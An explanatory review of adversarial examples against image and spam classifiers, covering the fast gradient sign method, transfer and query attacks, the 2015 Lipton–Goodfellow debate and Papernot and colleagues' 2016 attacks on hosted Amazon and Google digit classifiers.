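# Adversarial examples: whether attackers who lack the model can use them, and whether every learning algorithm is vulnerable

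## What an adversarial example is and what an attacker may know

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, while its true meaning or function stays the same. For example, an altered photograph of a panda still shows a panda but is labeled a gibbon, and an altered spam email gets past the filter while still selling the same thing. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces demonstrations on simple spam filters back to 2004. Research grew rapidly about ten years later, after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the name and found the same weakness in the neural networks that then led image recognition.

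Researchers have disagreed ever since about how much this matters in practice. One reason is that the textbook way of making an adversarial example requires a copy of the model, which a real attacker may not have. Researchers also disagree about whether all learning algorithms share the weakness or only some. Both arguments easily become confused because people use the same few words for different situations.

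### The definition in symbols

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For a digital image, x is a long list of numbers, one or more per pixel, often on a scale from 0 to 1. Most classifiers compute a score for every label and return the label with the highest score. The decision boundary between two labels is the set of inputs at which their scores are equal. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measure the distance from x to the nearest boundary as the size of the smallest change that gives x a different label.

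The attacker adds a change δ, called the perturbation, to the original input. In the form that Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, give, the task is to find a δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ c(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where c(x) is the true label and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The bars stand for some measure of size. The commonest choice is the largest change to any single input, so that ε = 0.02 means no pixel may move by more than 2% of its range. Other attacks limit the ordinary Euclidean length of δ, or the number of pixels that change at all.

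That version is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label t, so the condition becomes f(x + δ) = t. The difference matters when reading success rates, because an untargeted attack can succeed by causing a minor error. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, in which the model confuses two sled dogs, the Siberian husky and the Alaskan malamute. Making a model label a dog as an aeroplane is harder and more alarming.

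For the targeted problem, Szegedy and colleagues instead fixed the wrong label and searched for the smallest δ that produced it, keeping every pixel within its legal range. They found a δ that worked for every image they tried on every network they studied. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich, and the average change was about 0.0065.

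The budget ε stands in for the requirement that the meaning stay the same. Without a limit, the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers use ε for convenience, because nobody has a formula for what a person would notice or mind. Some changes, such as putting a sticker on a sign, exceed any usual budget but don't change the meaning.

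### The fast gradient sign method

To find a good δ, an attacker needs to know which way to push each pixel. The gradient gives these directions as a list of slopes, one per input, each measuring how fast some output of the model changes as that input changes. Training also uses the slopes of the loss, which measures how wrong the model is, to adjust the model's parameters and reduce the loss. The attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss.

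Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss, θ the parameters and y the true label. Every input moves by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope.

A linear model shows why this works so well. Its score is w·x, the sum of each input times a weight, and its label depends on whether the score is above or below zero. The slope for each input is its weight, so moving every input by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. No other change of at most ε per input lowers it more.

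Suppose a logistic regression model (a linear model that converts its score into a probability) has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. It gives an example a score of 0.8, which corresponds to 69% confidence in the positive label. An attacker can change each input by at most ε = 0.02. If every change lowers the score, the total shift is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1.0, so the score falls to −0.2 and the label flips. If each input instead moves by 0.02 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel. The typical net shift is then √1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.03, which leaves the score between 0.77 and 0.83.

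Fawzi and colleagues proved that the gap between random noise and worst-case changes is general. For a linear classifier with d inputs, random noise must be roughly √d times as large as the worst-case change to alter the label, or about 32 times as large when d is 1,000. The same result holds for curved boundaries that do not curve too sharply. Their theorem also covers an attacker who can pick the best change within a random 1% of the possible directions. That attacker needs a change only about ten times as large as the minimum, which may still be too small to see in a complex image.

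In the linear example, an attacker without the model needs only a decent guess at the signs of the weights, because the calculation doesn't use their sizes. If 75% of the guessed signs are right, 750 inputs shift the output in the desired direction and 250 shift it back, for a net shift of 0.5. At 60%, the net shift is still 0.2, about six times what random noise produces.

Experiments support the arithmetic. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and at ε = 0.25 the method raised the error to 99%. A change of 0.25 is plainly visible, but nearly all pixels in these images are either ink or blank, and people can still read the digits easily. The same paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, contains the often-reproduced panda example, in which a change of ε = 0.007 took GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network,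 from 57.7% confidence in "panda" to 99.3% in "gibbon". Random noise has far less effect. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale of 0 to 1, to handwritten digits, people could hardly read them, but a classifier still got 51% right. Directed changes of about 0.06 reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 0%.

The linear explanation is exact for linear models, but it is less clear whether it explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave almost linearly around each input, and took the success of the fast gradient method, which needs little computation, as evidence. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the network's output is less linear along the fast-gradient direction than along random ones, the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts. The method still fools deep networks, so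 the evidence that it works is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of why.

The fast gradient sign method is also far from the strongest attack. Later methods, of which projected gradient descent is the best known, take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each and pulling the result back inside the budget. Wiyatno and colleagues report that DeepFool, which moves step by step toward the nearest decision boundary, found perturbations five times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method on small images and ten times smaller on ImageNet. A model that resists one attack can therefore fail under another. The usual measure of resistance is robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under the strongest known attack within a given budget.

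### What the attacker may know

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) divides the attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. An attacker may know any combination of these, and may also be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs.

"White-box" almost always means that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, but "black-box" can have nearly opposite meanings. NIST uses it for an attacker who knows little about the model but may well be able to query it, whereas *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) calls the querying attacker grey-box and keeps "black-box" for one who never interacts with the target. It is safer to name an attack by what it uses. A white-box attack computes with the target's parameters.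 A query attack uses only the target's answers to inputs the attacker sends. A transfer attack builds the example on a surrogate model that the attacker owns, then tries it on a target the attacker cannot inspect.

In *SoK*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) collected published untargeted attacks on undefended ImageNet classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker knew. The table gives their success rates, which here means the share of altered images that the target misclassified. The bottom row comes from *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020).

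| What the attacker has | What it allows | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Full parameters | Computing the gradient directly | about 96–100% |
| Confidence scores | Estimating the gradient, or searching, by watching the scores move | 98.5% |
| Labels only | Feeling out the decision boundary | 99.5% |
| A surrogate model, no queries | A white-box attack on the surrogate, then a blind attempt on the target | 72–93% for three attacks, 19% for a fourth |
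| Nothing but a few images of the right kind | The same, on a makeshift surrogate | about 69% |

The figures are rough because they come from separate papers with different budgets and different measures of size. Only these differences can make attacks that use labels appear to beat attacks that use parameters, since anyone with the parameters can compute the scores, and anyone with the scores can read off the label. The rates also include mistakes the models would have made anyway. These classifiers got about a quarter of unaltered images wrong, so an attack that did nothing would "succeed" about 25% of the time. Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose squaring the rates with and without the attack and subtracting, which gives a useless attack a score of zero.

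With confidence scores, an attacker can recover the gradient by changing one input at a time and measuring how much the score changes. For the linear model above, 1,001 queries would reveal every weight. Real images have too many pixels to test one by one, so practical attacks change many at once in random patterns. When the attacker sees only labels, a common approach is to start from an image that the target already puts in the wrong class and move it step by step towards the original, keeping it on the wrong side of the boundary throughout.

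According to NIST, recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Harder goals require more, and Suya and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 in a test of targeted attacks where the attacker saw only the top score. Fees, rate limits and the risk of detection affect whether an attacker can send that many. Many commercial services return scores for only the few most likely labels, but only one of the 164 attacks that Suya and colleagues surveyed was explicitly designed for that setting.

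An attacker using a transfer attack gets no feedback. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who cannot query the victim's scanner and has to hope the file gets through. The high success rates in the table also depend on what the attacker has. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says that transfer attacks need no information about the model but assume the attacker has the training data. Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that most of the transfer attacks they studied also used the target's training procedure, and that this was treated as a given in the papers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, a transfer attack with the target's training data succeeded 92.6% of the time, while one with unrelated data succeeded 47.2% of the time. The comparison is loose because the second attack faced a custom-built model, but the difference is in the expected direction. Suya and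 colleagues think the most likely real attacker has plenty of roughly similar data but none from the target's own source. They found no attack designed for that situation.

Li and colleagues gave the attacker even less to work with: no model, no queries and no training set, only up to 20 images from two categories. An ordinary classifier trained on so few images makes a poor surrogate, and examples built on it left eight ImageNet models with 81.29% accuracy on average. They instead trained a small network to redraw every image from one category as a single chosen picture of that category, and to do the same for the other category. The network can only do this by telling the two categories apart. Examples built on its best version cut average accuracy to 31.26%. Against a commercial celebrity recogniser, with ten face images per surrogate, accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40%. However, the perturbation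 limit was large, since ε = 0.1 is about two and a half times the 10/256 used by the strongest transfer attack in the table. At ε = 0.08, the recogniser still got 33.67% right.

### Existence, transfer and gain

Three questions run together in much of the writing on this subject, and evidence for one often gets used to settle another.

White-box attacks are the right tool for testing whether a particular model has adversarial examples within a particular budget. Attackers with full knowledge of a model are rare in practice, but NIST says the main reason to study them is that they show the worst case. A successful attack proves that adversarial examples exist, but if an attack fails, a stronger one may still find them. Even a successful white-box attack doesn't show whether someone without the model's parameters could find these examples.

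Whether an adversarial example made for one model fools another depends on both models. Szegedy and colleagues found that some examples transfer between networks. But a high transfer rate between two networks trained on the same photographs is weak evidence that examples made on a surrogate trained on different photographs will transfer. It is even weaker evidence of cross-technique transfer, which is transfer between different kinds of models, such as from logistic regression to a decision tree.

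Whether an attacker would gain by using an adversarial example depends on what the attacker wants, what an attempt requires and what else would work. Attackers don't need transfer if they can query the target, or gradients if a simpler trick works. Fenaux and Kerschbaum repeat an earlier complaint that most research in the field addressed abstract scenarios unconnected to any specific security problem, and they think this is still partly true. For example, laboratory attacks have a perturbation budget that keeps every pixel within ε of the original, but a spammer has no reason to keep an email close to an earlier draft, as long as it reaches the inbox and still sells the product.

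## The 2015 exchange between Lipton and Goodfellow

An early public argument over whether attackers can use adversarial examples took place in two posts on KDnuggets, a news and tutorial site for data scientists. Zachary Lipton, then a PhD student at the University of California, San Diego, wrote the first, dated 26 January 2015. Ian Goodfellow, a Google researcher who had co-written *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replied in a post dated 15 July 2015.

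### What prompted it

Szegedy and colleagues first posted their paper on imperceptible changes in December 2013. KDnuggets covered it in June 2014 in *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?*, where Ran Bi, a master's student at New York University, wondered whether the human brain has similar blind spots. Bi found it even more surprising that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on different data. This coverage of transfer appeared on the site seven months before Lipton's post.

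Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, then took the opposite approach and looked for images that mean nothing to a person but that a network labels with high confidence. They called these fooling images. Their search imitates natural selection. It keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each label, picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the stored image for any label on which it scores higher.

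Against LeNet, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the search needed fewer than 50 generations to produce static that the network classified as a digit with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across its 1,000 labels was about 22%, although 45 labels reached 99%. A second version of the search built images from regular patterns and reached a median confidence of 88% in 5,000 generations. These images often contained part of the labeled object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.

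A fooling image has no true meaning to preserve, so it is not an adversarial example in the sense defined earlier. Press coverage tended to conflate the two, and each of the KDnuggets posts discusses both.

On 6 January 2015 Slate's *Artificial intelligence can't recognize these simple images*, first published in Wired, showed readers some black and yellow bars that a network classified as a school bus with more than 99% certainty. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning can be easily fooled* (2015) reported that the search for such images starts from a real image, but the version that produced static starts from random noise. Nguyen and colleagues had raised the possibility of attacks on face-recognition cameras, search rankings and driverless cars. A Cornell University release that March was headlined *Images that fool computer vision raise security concerns* (2015).

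### Lipton's argument

Lipton called his post *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, a play on Bi's title. He mostly criticized the coverage. He praised the paper by Szegedy and colleagues as well written and modest in its claims, and he thought the adversarial case was worth studying.

Lipton argued that an attacker needs access to a network to optimise an image so that the network gets it wrong, and that having this access "may not always be realistic". He gave the example of a spammer who can send emails and see which ones Google's filter marks as spam, but is unlikely to get hold of the filter itself and so can't tune a message against it. He said the same of face detection, where an attacker would need the underlying network to doctor a photograph precisely.

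Even in the spam example, a spammer who can see which emails Google blocks could use that information in a query attack, though each email reveals only one yes or no. Lipton was right that this is much less than having the filter, but he didn't discuss how much an attacker might do with it. Researchers have since tested this on real email filters.

One of the two papers Lipton was discussing also worked largely without the network's parameters. Lipton wrote that Nguyen and colleagues used gradient ascent, which requires the parameters. But they used it for only one of their three kinds of fooling image, and made the other two with an evolutionary search that uses only the network's confidence scores. The search needs a great many scores, which would be hard to get from a service the attacker doesn't control.

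Lipton's other main point was that nearly all machine learning algorithms are vulnerable to adversarial examples. He started with a logistic regression that has thousands of features. If one feature is a number without a natural limit, an attacker can set it very high or very low and leave the rest alone. The model in the earlier worked example had weights of 0.05 or −0.05 and gave an input a score of 0.8. If a feature with a weight of −0.05 counted the words in an email, adding 20 words would lower the score by 1.0, to −0.2, and flip the label.

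This doesn't work for images, because a pixel has a fixed range. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing one pixel in that model shifts the score by at most 0.05, so an attacker would have to move at least 17 pixels from one end of the scale to the other. Lipton acknowledged that the limit on pixel values was a crucial difference. His example lacks the mechanism that Goodfellow and colleagues had described the month before, in which many tiny changes add up.

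His other example was a decision tree, which sorts an input by asking about one feature at a time until it reaches a label. If the last question separates two labels, changing the answer to that question changes the label, so altering one feature is again enough.

Neither example quite establishes that the altered input keeps its meaning. Lipton suggested that a person who can take in only a few of the thousands of features might not notice the change. But an unnoticed change may still defeat the attacker's purpose, for example by removing the link the spammer wanted people to click. Whether changing a single feature produces an adversarial example depends on what that feature does.

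He found the fooling images even less surprising. Recognisable pictures make up a minuscule part of all possible combinations of pixels, so anyone looking for nonsense images has nearly the whole space to search. He pointed out that any linear classifier will confidently label some inputs that are far from both its decision boundary and any data it has seen.

Goodfellow and colleagues had measured something close to this by feeding 10,000 samples of random noise to several digit classifiers and counting an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. A maxout network, a type of deep network, made an error on 98.35% of the samples. Softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two labels, made an error on 59.8%, which supports Lipton's view that simple models share the problem. However, a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only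 near particular points it has learned, made no errors.

Lipton wrote that the findings are shocking only to someone who expects a network to have human-like cognition. He added that the fooling images might surprise people because networks had come to rival humans at recognising objects, and he thought it reasonable to distinguish the two. These remarks concern how surprising the findings are, and he did not argue that the difference between networks and people makes attacks less dangerous. He ended by hoping for more work on algorithms that resist adversarial examples.

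### Goodfellow's reply

Goodfellow and Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, had discussed Lipton's post in its comments. The site's editor, Gregory Piatetsky, thought readers would miss the discussion there and asked Goodfellow to expand on it. Goodfellow then wrote *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, which lists eight "myths" and answers each with a "fact".

Only one of the eight myths clearly matches a claim Lipton had made, that an attacker must have access to the model. Lipton had already agreed with Goodfellow in rejecting another, that deep learning is more vulnerable than other methods. The myth that nobody knows whether the brain makes similar mistakes is closer to Bi's article from the year before.

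On access, Goodfellow replied that adversarial examples carry over between models trained for the same task, even when their architectures and training sets differ. An attacker without access to the target model can therefore use a transfer attack, crafting examples on another model and using them against the target.

This is consistent with Lipton's premise, since the attacker still optimises against a model and needs full access to it. Goodfellow denied only that it has to be the victim's model. His reply defeats Lipton's conclusion if transfer succeeds often enough to make an attack worthwhile, but he gave no success rates in the post. The condition that both models perform the same task is also harder to meet in some cases than in others. Anyone can download labelled photographs of animals, but someone attacking Google's spam filter has to guess what Google counts as spam and which parts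 of an email the filter examines.

Goodfellow's own illustration, the panda that GoogLeNet labels a gibbon, also raises a problem of access. According to the caption, the change is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image used for publication. Image files commonly store each colour value as one of 256 levels, and saving the altered panda that way would erase the perturbation. Anyone carrying out this particular attack must therefore be able to feed numbers directly into the network. Larger perturbations survive being saved, so this is a limit of the panda example and doesn't refute transfer.

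Goodfellow wrote that his team had so far generated adversarial examples for every model it had tested, including nearest neighbour, a simple method that gives an input the label of the most similar training example. He presented this as evidence from a sample of models, not as proof that every algorithm is vulnerable.

It is also in tension with one of his earlier results. In the 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks resistant to adversarial examples. Their shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its confidence dropped sharply on the ones it got wrong. The post defines an adversarial example as one that makes a classifier wrong with high confidence. The RBF network was mostly resistant by that definition, but not by the looser one in the previous section.

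Goodfellow thought deep learning had the better prospects. According to the post, deep networks with adversarial training were the most resistant technique his team had studied. The 2014 paper had reported that adversarial training cut a maxout network's error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. It explained that a linear model can't keep its output steady around each training example while still giving different examples different labels, whereas a network with enough hidden units can represent such a function, although training may not find it.

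Goodfellow wrote that if human brains made the same kind of mistakes as machine learning models, adversarial examples made for those models would transfer to us and we would see them as optical illusions. We don't, so he concluded that our brains must differ. He used the same observation to argue that correct classification is possible, and that a system that only refuses suspicious inputs isn't good enough, since a spammer would still gain from producing examples it refuses.

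The argument is good evidence that people resist adversarial examples made for machines, but weaker evidence that people have none of their own. Nobody can compute a gradient through a brain, so nobody has tried on people the white-box attack that works so well on networks. Examples often fail to transfer even between two networks.

Goodfellow also answered people who think adversarial examples don't matter because they don't occur in practice. He agreed that they are very unlikely to arise naturally, but gave two reasons why they still matter. The first was that adversarial training can make a model more accurate on ordinary inputs. In the 2014 paper, it reduced the error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to about 0.78% with a larger network. His second reason was that some systems do have an adversary, and like Lipton he used a spammer as the example. He later came to doubt the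 strength of the security case.

### The transfer figures already in print

Some of the evidence for Goodfellow's reply on access was available before Lipton wrote. Szegedy and colleagues had split a set of handwritten digits into halves and trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other. They then tried examples made for each network on the other two. Goodfellow and colleagues ran several comparisons in 2014, also on digits. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether fooling images transfer between networks. The paper first appeared in December 2014, but the figures below come from the April 2015 version, which came out between the two posts.

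| Source | Images made on | Tried on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | A digit network | A different shape, same half of the data | 6–26% misclassified, or 96–98% with the change enlarged |
| Szegedy and colleagues | A digit network | A network trained on the other half | 5–8% misclassified, or 22–50% with the change enlarged |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | One digit network | The average of 12 networks, including that one | 87.9% misclassified |
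| Goodfellow and colleagues | An adversarially trained network | An ordinary network | 40.9% misclassified |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | An ordinary network | An adversarially trained network | 19.6% misclassified |
| Nguyen and colleagues | An ImageNet network (fooling images) | The same design, trained from a different random start | 64.4% given the same label |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GoogLeNet (fooling images) | AlexNet | 20.7% given the same label |

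The first two rows show how much the size of the perturbation matters. The original perturbations averaged about 0.06 per pixel, just large enough to fool the network they were made for. At that size, they caused only two to four times as many errors on a network trained on the other half of the data as random noise did, and random noise caused errors of 2–3%. Enlarging them to 0.1 made them far more effective, while random noise of the same size still caused errors below 3%. An attacker without access to the target model would therefore benefit from using larger perturbations than are needed to fool the surrogate. Goodfellow and colleagues let every pixel change by 0.25, which probably explains part of their higher rates.

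The 87.9% comes from the easiest case in the table. All 12 networks had the same training data and type of architecture, and one of them was the surrogate. Examples aimed at the whole group did only slightly better, at 91.1%.

Examples made on an ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one slightly more often (19.6%) than examples computed from its own gradients (17.9%). This is odd, and the likely reason is that the one-step method is a weak white-box attack.

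Fooling images transferred with less confidence than the label agreement suggests. The two ImageNet networks of the same design both gave the same label with at least 99% confidence for only about 6% of the images. Still, AlexNet chooses among 1,000 labels, so its 20.7% agreement with GoogLeNet is far above chance.

These figures support the claim that adversarial examples transfer, and they are evidence against the idea that an attacker must have the victim's model. They are much weaker evidence that transfer would have worked on Google's spam filter or a commercial face detector in 2015. Every surrogate in the table learned from the same collection of images as its target, or from the other half of that collection, and none of the targets was a product in use.

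### Having adversarial examples and sharing them

Lipton and Goodfellow both thought it was a mistake to treat adversarial examples as a special defect of deep learning. They also both saw spam as a natural place to look for real adversaries and wanted more resistant algorithms. They disagreed about whether attackers without access to the model can use adversarial examples, and their points of agreement don't settle that question.

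"Every algorithm has adversarial examples" means that for each model f, some small δ fools f, and this δ can differ between models. "The same example fools every algorithm" means that a single δ fools them all. The second claim implies the first, but not vice versa.

Two models can both be vulnerable to adversarial examples even if examples made for one don't transfer to the other. Suppose one linear classifier uses only the left half of an image, another uses only the right half, and both classify digits accurately. The fast gradient sign method can fool either one. But an example made for the first leaves the right half unchanged, because the first classifier's weights there are all zero, so the second classifier's score doesn't change. The same can happen with Lipton's decision tree, because switching the one feature that matters to a particular tree may not affect another tree that doesn't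 use it.

Transfer is a matter of degree, and an attacker can use examples that fool the target often enough, even if they don't fool every model. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that examples transfer because networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, so a perturbation that pushes one network in the wrong direction pushes the others too.

To test this, they took altered digits that a maxout network had misclassified and showed them to two simpler models. Softmax regression, which is linear, gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Some of that gap arises because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. Among the digits that each simpler model got wrong, softmax regression agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. Even 54.3% is well above chance,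 since there are nine wrong answers to choose from, but the explanation predicts less agreement for models that behave less linearly. A fuller test across different kinds of models came only in 2016.

### Claims to test

The exchange leaves several claims that evidence could settle separately:

1. **Every learning algorithm has adversarial examples.** A method that keeps high robust accuracy on a useful task would count against this.
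2. **Examples made on one kind of model fool other kinds.** This needs success rates for each pair of methods, since an average can hide pairs where transfer fails.
3. **A spammer who sees only which emails get through can't do much with that.** Lipton's example assumes this, and someone can check it by probing a filter.
4. **An attacker can fool a commercial product using a surrogate.** This needs tests on products whose training data the attacker hasn't seen.
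5. **People aren't fooled by the same images.** Goodfellow relied on everyday observation here, and a controlled experiment could find smaller effects.
6. **Attackers with something to gain actually use adversarial examples.** Records of real attacks bear on this more directly than any laboratory success rate.

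## One digit-recognition task, five learning methods

Most of the transfer figures published by 2015 came from pairs of neural networks. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow ran a broader test in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). They trained five kinds of classifier to read handwritten digits and tried the adversarial examples made for each kind on the others. They also attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using only the labels those classifiers returned. They concluded that machine learning methods are in general vulnerable to attackers without access to the model, "regardless of their structure", which goes further than their results support.

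### Making examples for each method

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The five methods were a neural network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and nearest neighbor. The fast gradient sign method works directly on the neural network and logistic regression, but the other three methods needed a different approach.

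Nearest neighbor gives an image the label of the closest training image, so its output jumps between labels and has no useful gradient. Papernot and colleagues took the gradient of a smoothed version instead, which averages the labels of all the training images and gives closer images much more weight.

A linear support vector machine separates each digit from the other nine with a flat boundary, placed as far as possible from the nearest training examples. To disguise a 7, the attack pushes the image straight toward the boundary between 7s and everything else:

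x′ = x − ε · w/‖w‖,

where w is the list of weights that defines that boundary.

For the decision tree, they turned the weakness Lipton had described into an algorithm. It starts at the leaf where the image ends up, climbs to the nearest fork that also leads to a leaf with a different label, and changes only the pixels tested on the way to that leaf.

They tried to keep the changes similar in size across methods. Each pixel could change by 0.25 in the attacks on the network, logistic regression and nearest neighbor. By their measure of total change, the examples for the network, logistic regression and the support vector machine averaged 11.5%. The attack on the decision tree has no setting for the size of the changes, which averaged only 1.05%.

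### Who fools whom

One comparison kept the method the same and varied the data. Papernot and colleagues split the training digits into five sets of 10,000, trained one model per method on each set, and tested examples made for one model on the other four models trained with the same method, using ε = 0.3 for the gradient attacks. The other comparison tested whether examples made for a model trained with one method transferred to models trained with other methods, with every model trained on the same 50,000 digits. The table gives the main results.

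| Examples made for | Tried on | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Logistic regression trained on other digits | over 94% |
| Neural network | Neural network trained on other digits | at least 49% |
| Logistic regression | Support vector machine | 91.43% |
| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 87.42% |
| Logistic regression | A vote among all five methods | 44.14% |
| Each of the five methods in turn | Decision tree | 47.20–89.29% |
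| Each of the five methods in turn | Neural network | 0.82–38.27% |

Adversarial examples clearly transfer between techniques, sometimes at very high rates, but the transfer is lopsided. Examples made for the network fooled the tree at least 47.20% of the time, while examples made for the tree fooled the network at most 38.27% of the time. The network's range probably includes examples made for the network itself. If so, the highest rate at which other methods' examples fooled it may be below 38.27%. Papernot and colleagues described nearest neighbor as resilient to examples made for other methods.

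Even a vote among all five methods misclassified 44.14% of the examples made for logistic regression, probably because those examples fooled several of the methods at once.

### Training a surrogate from the target's labels

In the cross-technique comparison, the attacker's model had the same training data as the target. Papernot and colleagues then removed that advantage. They assumed an attacker who starts with 100 digit images and can ask the target to label others, but sees only the label and no confidence score. The attack goes as follows:

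1. Send the 100 images to the target and record its labels.
2. Train a surrogate on those labels.
3. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel a small step, up or down, according to the slope of the surrogate's score for the label the target gave.
4. Send the new images to the target, add its labels to the training set and train the surrogate again.
5. After several rounds of steps 3 and 4, make adversarial examples on the surrogate and try them on the target.

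Step 3 adds the image x + λ · sign(∇ₓ s(x)), where s is the surrogate's score for the target's label and λ is the step size, 0.1 in the tests on their own models. This is the fast gradient sign method used for a different purpose. Random images would mostly add no new information, but these lie in the directions in which the surrogate predicts the answer is most likely to change, so the target's labels correct the surrogate where corrections are useful.

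The training set doubles each round, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds and 102,400 after ten. To limit this growth, the researchers made new images from only 400 randomly chosen ones per round after the third, which cut the ten-round total to 3,600 queries. They also found that reversing the direction of the step every few rounds gave a closer copy.

With both refinements, a network surrogate agreed with the target on 77–83% of test digits when the target was a network, logistic regression, support vector machine or nearest neighbor, but on only 49% when it was a decision tree. Logistic regression surrogates were somewhat less accurate copies but learned faster. Support vector machines worked as surrogates only for other support vector machines. When the target was a network or logistic regression, they matched about 12% of its labels, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

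A surrogate that disagrees with the target on a fifth of the digits can still be useful to an attacker. As the linear example in the first section showed, an attacker can do a lot of damage with only a decent guess at which way to push each pixel.

### The Amazon and Google classifiers

Amazon and Google both sold services that automatically trained a classifier on data that customers uploaded. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training digits to each service and attacked the resulting models without access to their internals, using ε = 0.3. On unaltered digits, Amazon's model was 92.17% accurate and Google's was 92% accurate, so each already misclassified about 8%. The table shows how many of the 10,000 altered digits each model misclassified.

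| Surrogate | Queries | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| Neural network | 800 | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| Logistic regression, with both refinements | 2,000 | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| Neural network, with both refinements | 2,000 | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% | 97.17% |

This answers Lipton's point about access. The attackers succeeded with 800 labels, without seeing the models' parameters or knowing which learning methods the companies used.

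The targets were easy, though. An accuracy of 92% is poor for this task, since the maxout network in Goodfellow's 2014 paper got more than 99% of the same digits right. After the attack, Papernot and colleagues found in Amazon's documentation that the service used logistic regression. So the 96.19% came from using one logistic regression against another, the most transferable pairing in their own tests. They suspected that Google, which hadn't disclosed its method, used something similarly simple.

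They also tried to defend Google's service by adding adversarial examples to the training digits and having it train a new model. The new model classified 91.25% of unaltered digits correctly, but adversarial examples made with a new neural-network surrogate still fooled it 94.2% of the time after three rounds and 100% after six. They blamed the model's simplicity, which fits Goodfellow's earlier argument that linear models can't benefit much from adversarial training.

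### How much structure matters

Results from two hosted models, one of them logistic regression, are not enough evidence that models are vulnerable regardless of structure. The paper's own results show that structure matters a great deal. Adversarial examples made using logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time, but fooled the network no more than 38.27% of the time. Researchers have also since proved that some nearest-neighbor and tree models withstand small changes to their inputs.

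A low transfer rate doesn't necessarily make a model safe. In *Learning Securely*, Papernot told Communications of the ACM that "for an adversary, sometimes just a small success rate is enough". An attacker who can fail without consequences can keep trying, though the network is still harder to fool than the tree.

Another problem is that changes of 0.25 or 0.3 are plainly visible, and they are unusually easy to remove from these images. Nearly every pixel is close to black or white, so rounding each one to the nearer extreme would undo most of a 0.3 change. This would not work on a photograph full of intermediate shades.

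The results are harder to interpret because the examples made for the tree were changed less than a tenth as much in total as the others, so they were bound to transfer worse. The network's 0.82% probably comes from these examples, and it may show only that they were barely altered.

The tree's vulnerability also depends partly on how the attack changes the image. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues examined random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote, trained to tell 8s from 9s. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028 in an image of a 9, so the tree classified it as an 8. Training sets a tree's thresholds using values that occur in the data, so the threshold for a pixel that is usually black in one class and white in the other is often close to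 one extreme. An attack that changes nearly every pixel slightly is almost certain to cross some of these thresholds.

The same researchers then attacked detectors of malicious Android apps, where the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 yes-or-no features to an app. Random forests resisted the attacks much better there, because so few changes rarely affected enough trees to change the forest's classification.

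### Why examples transfer

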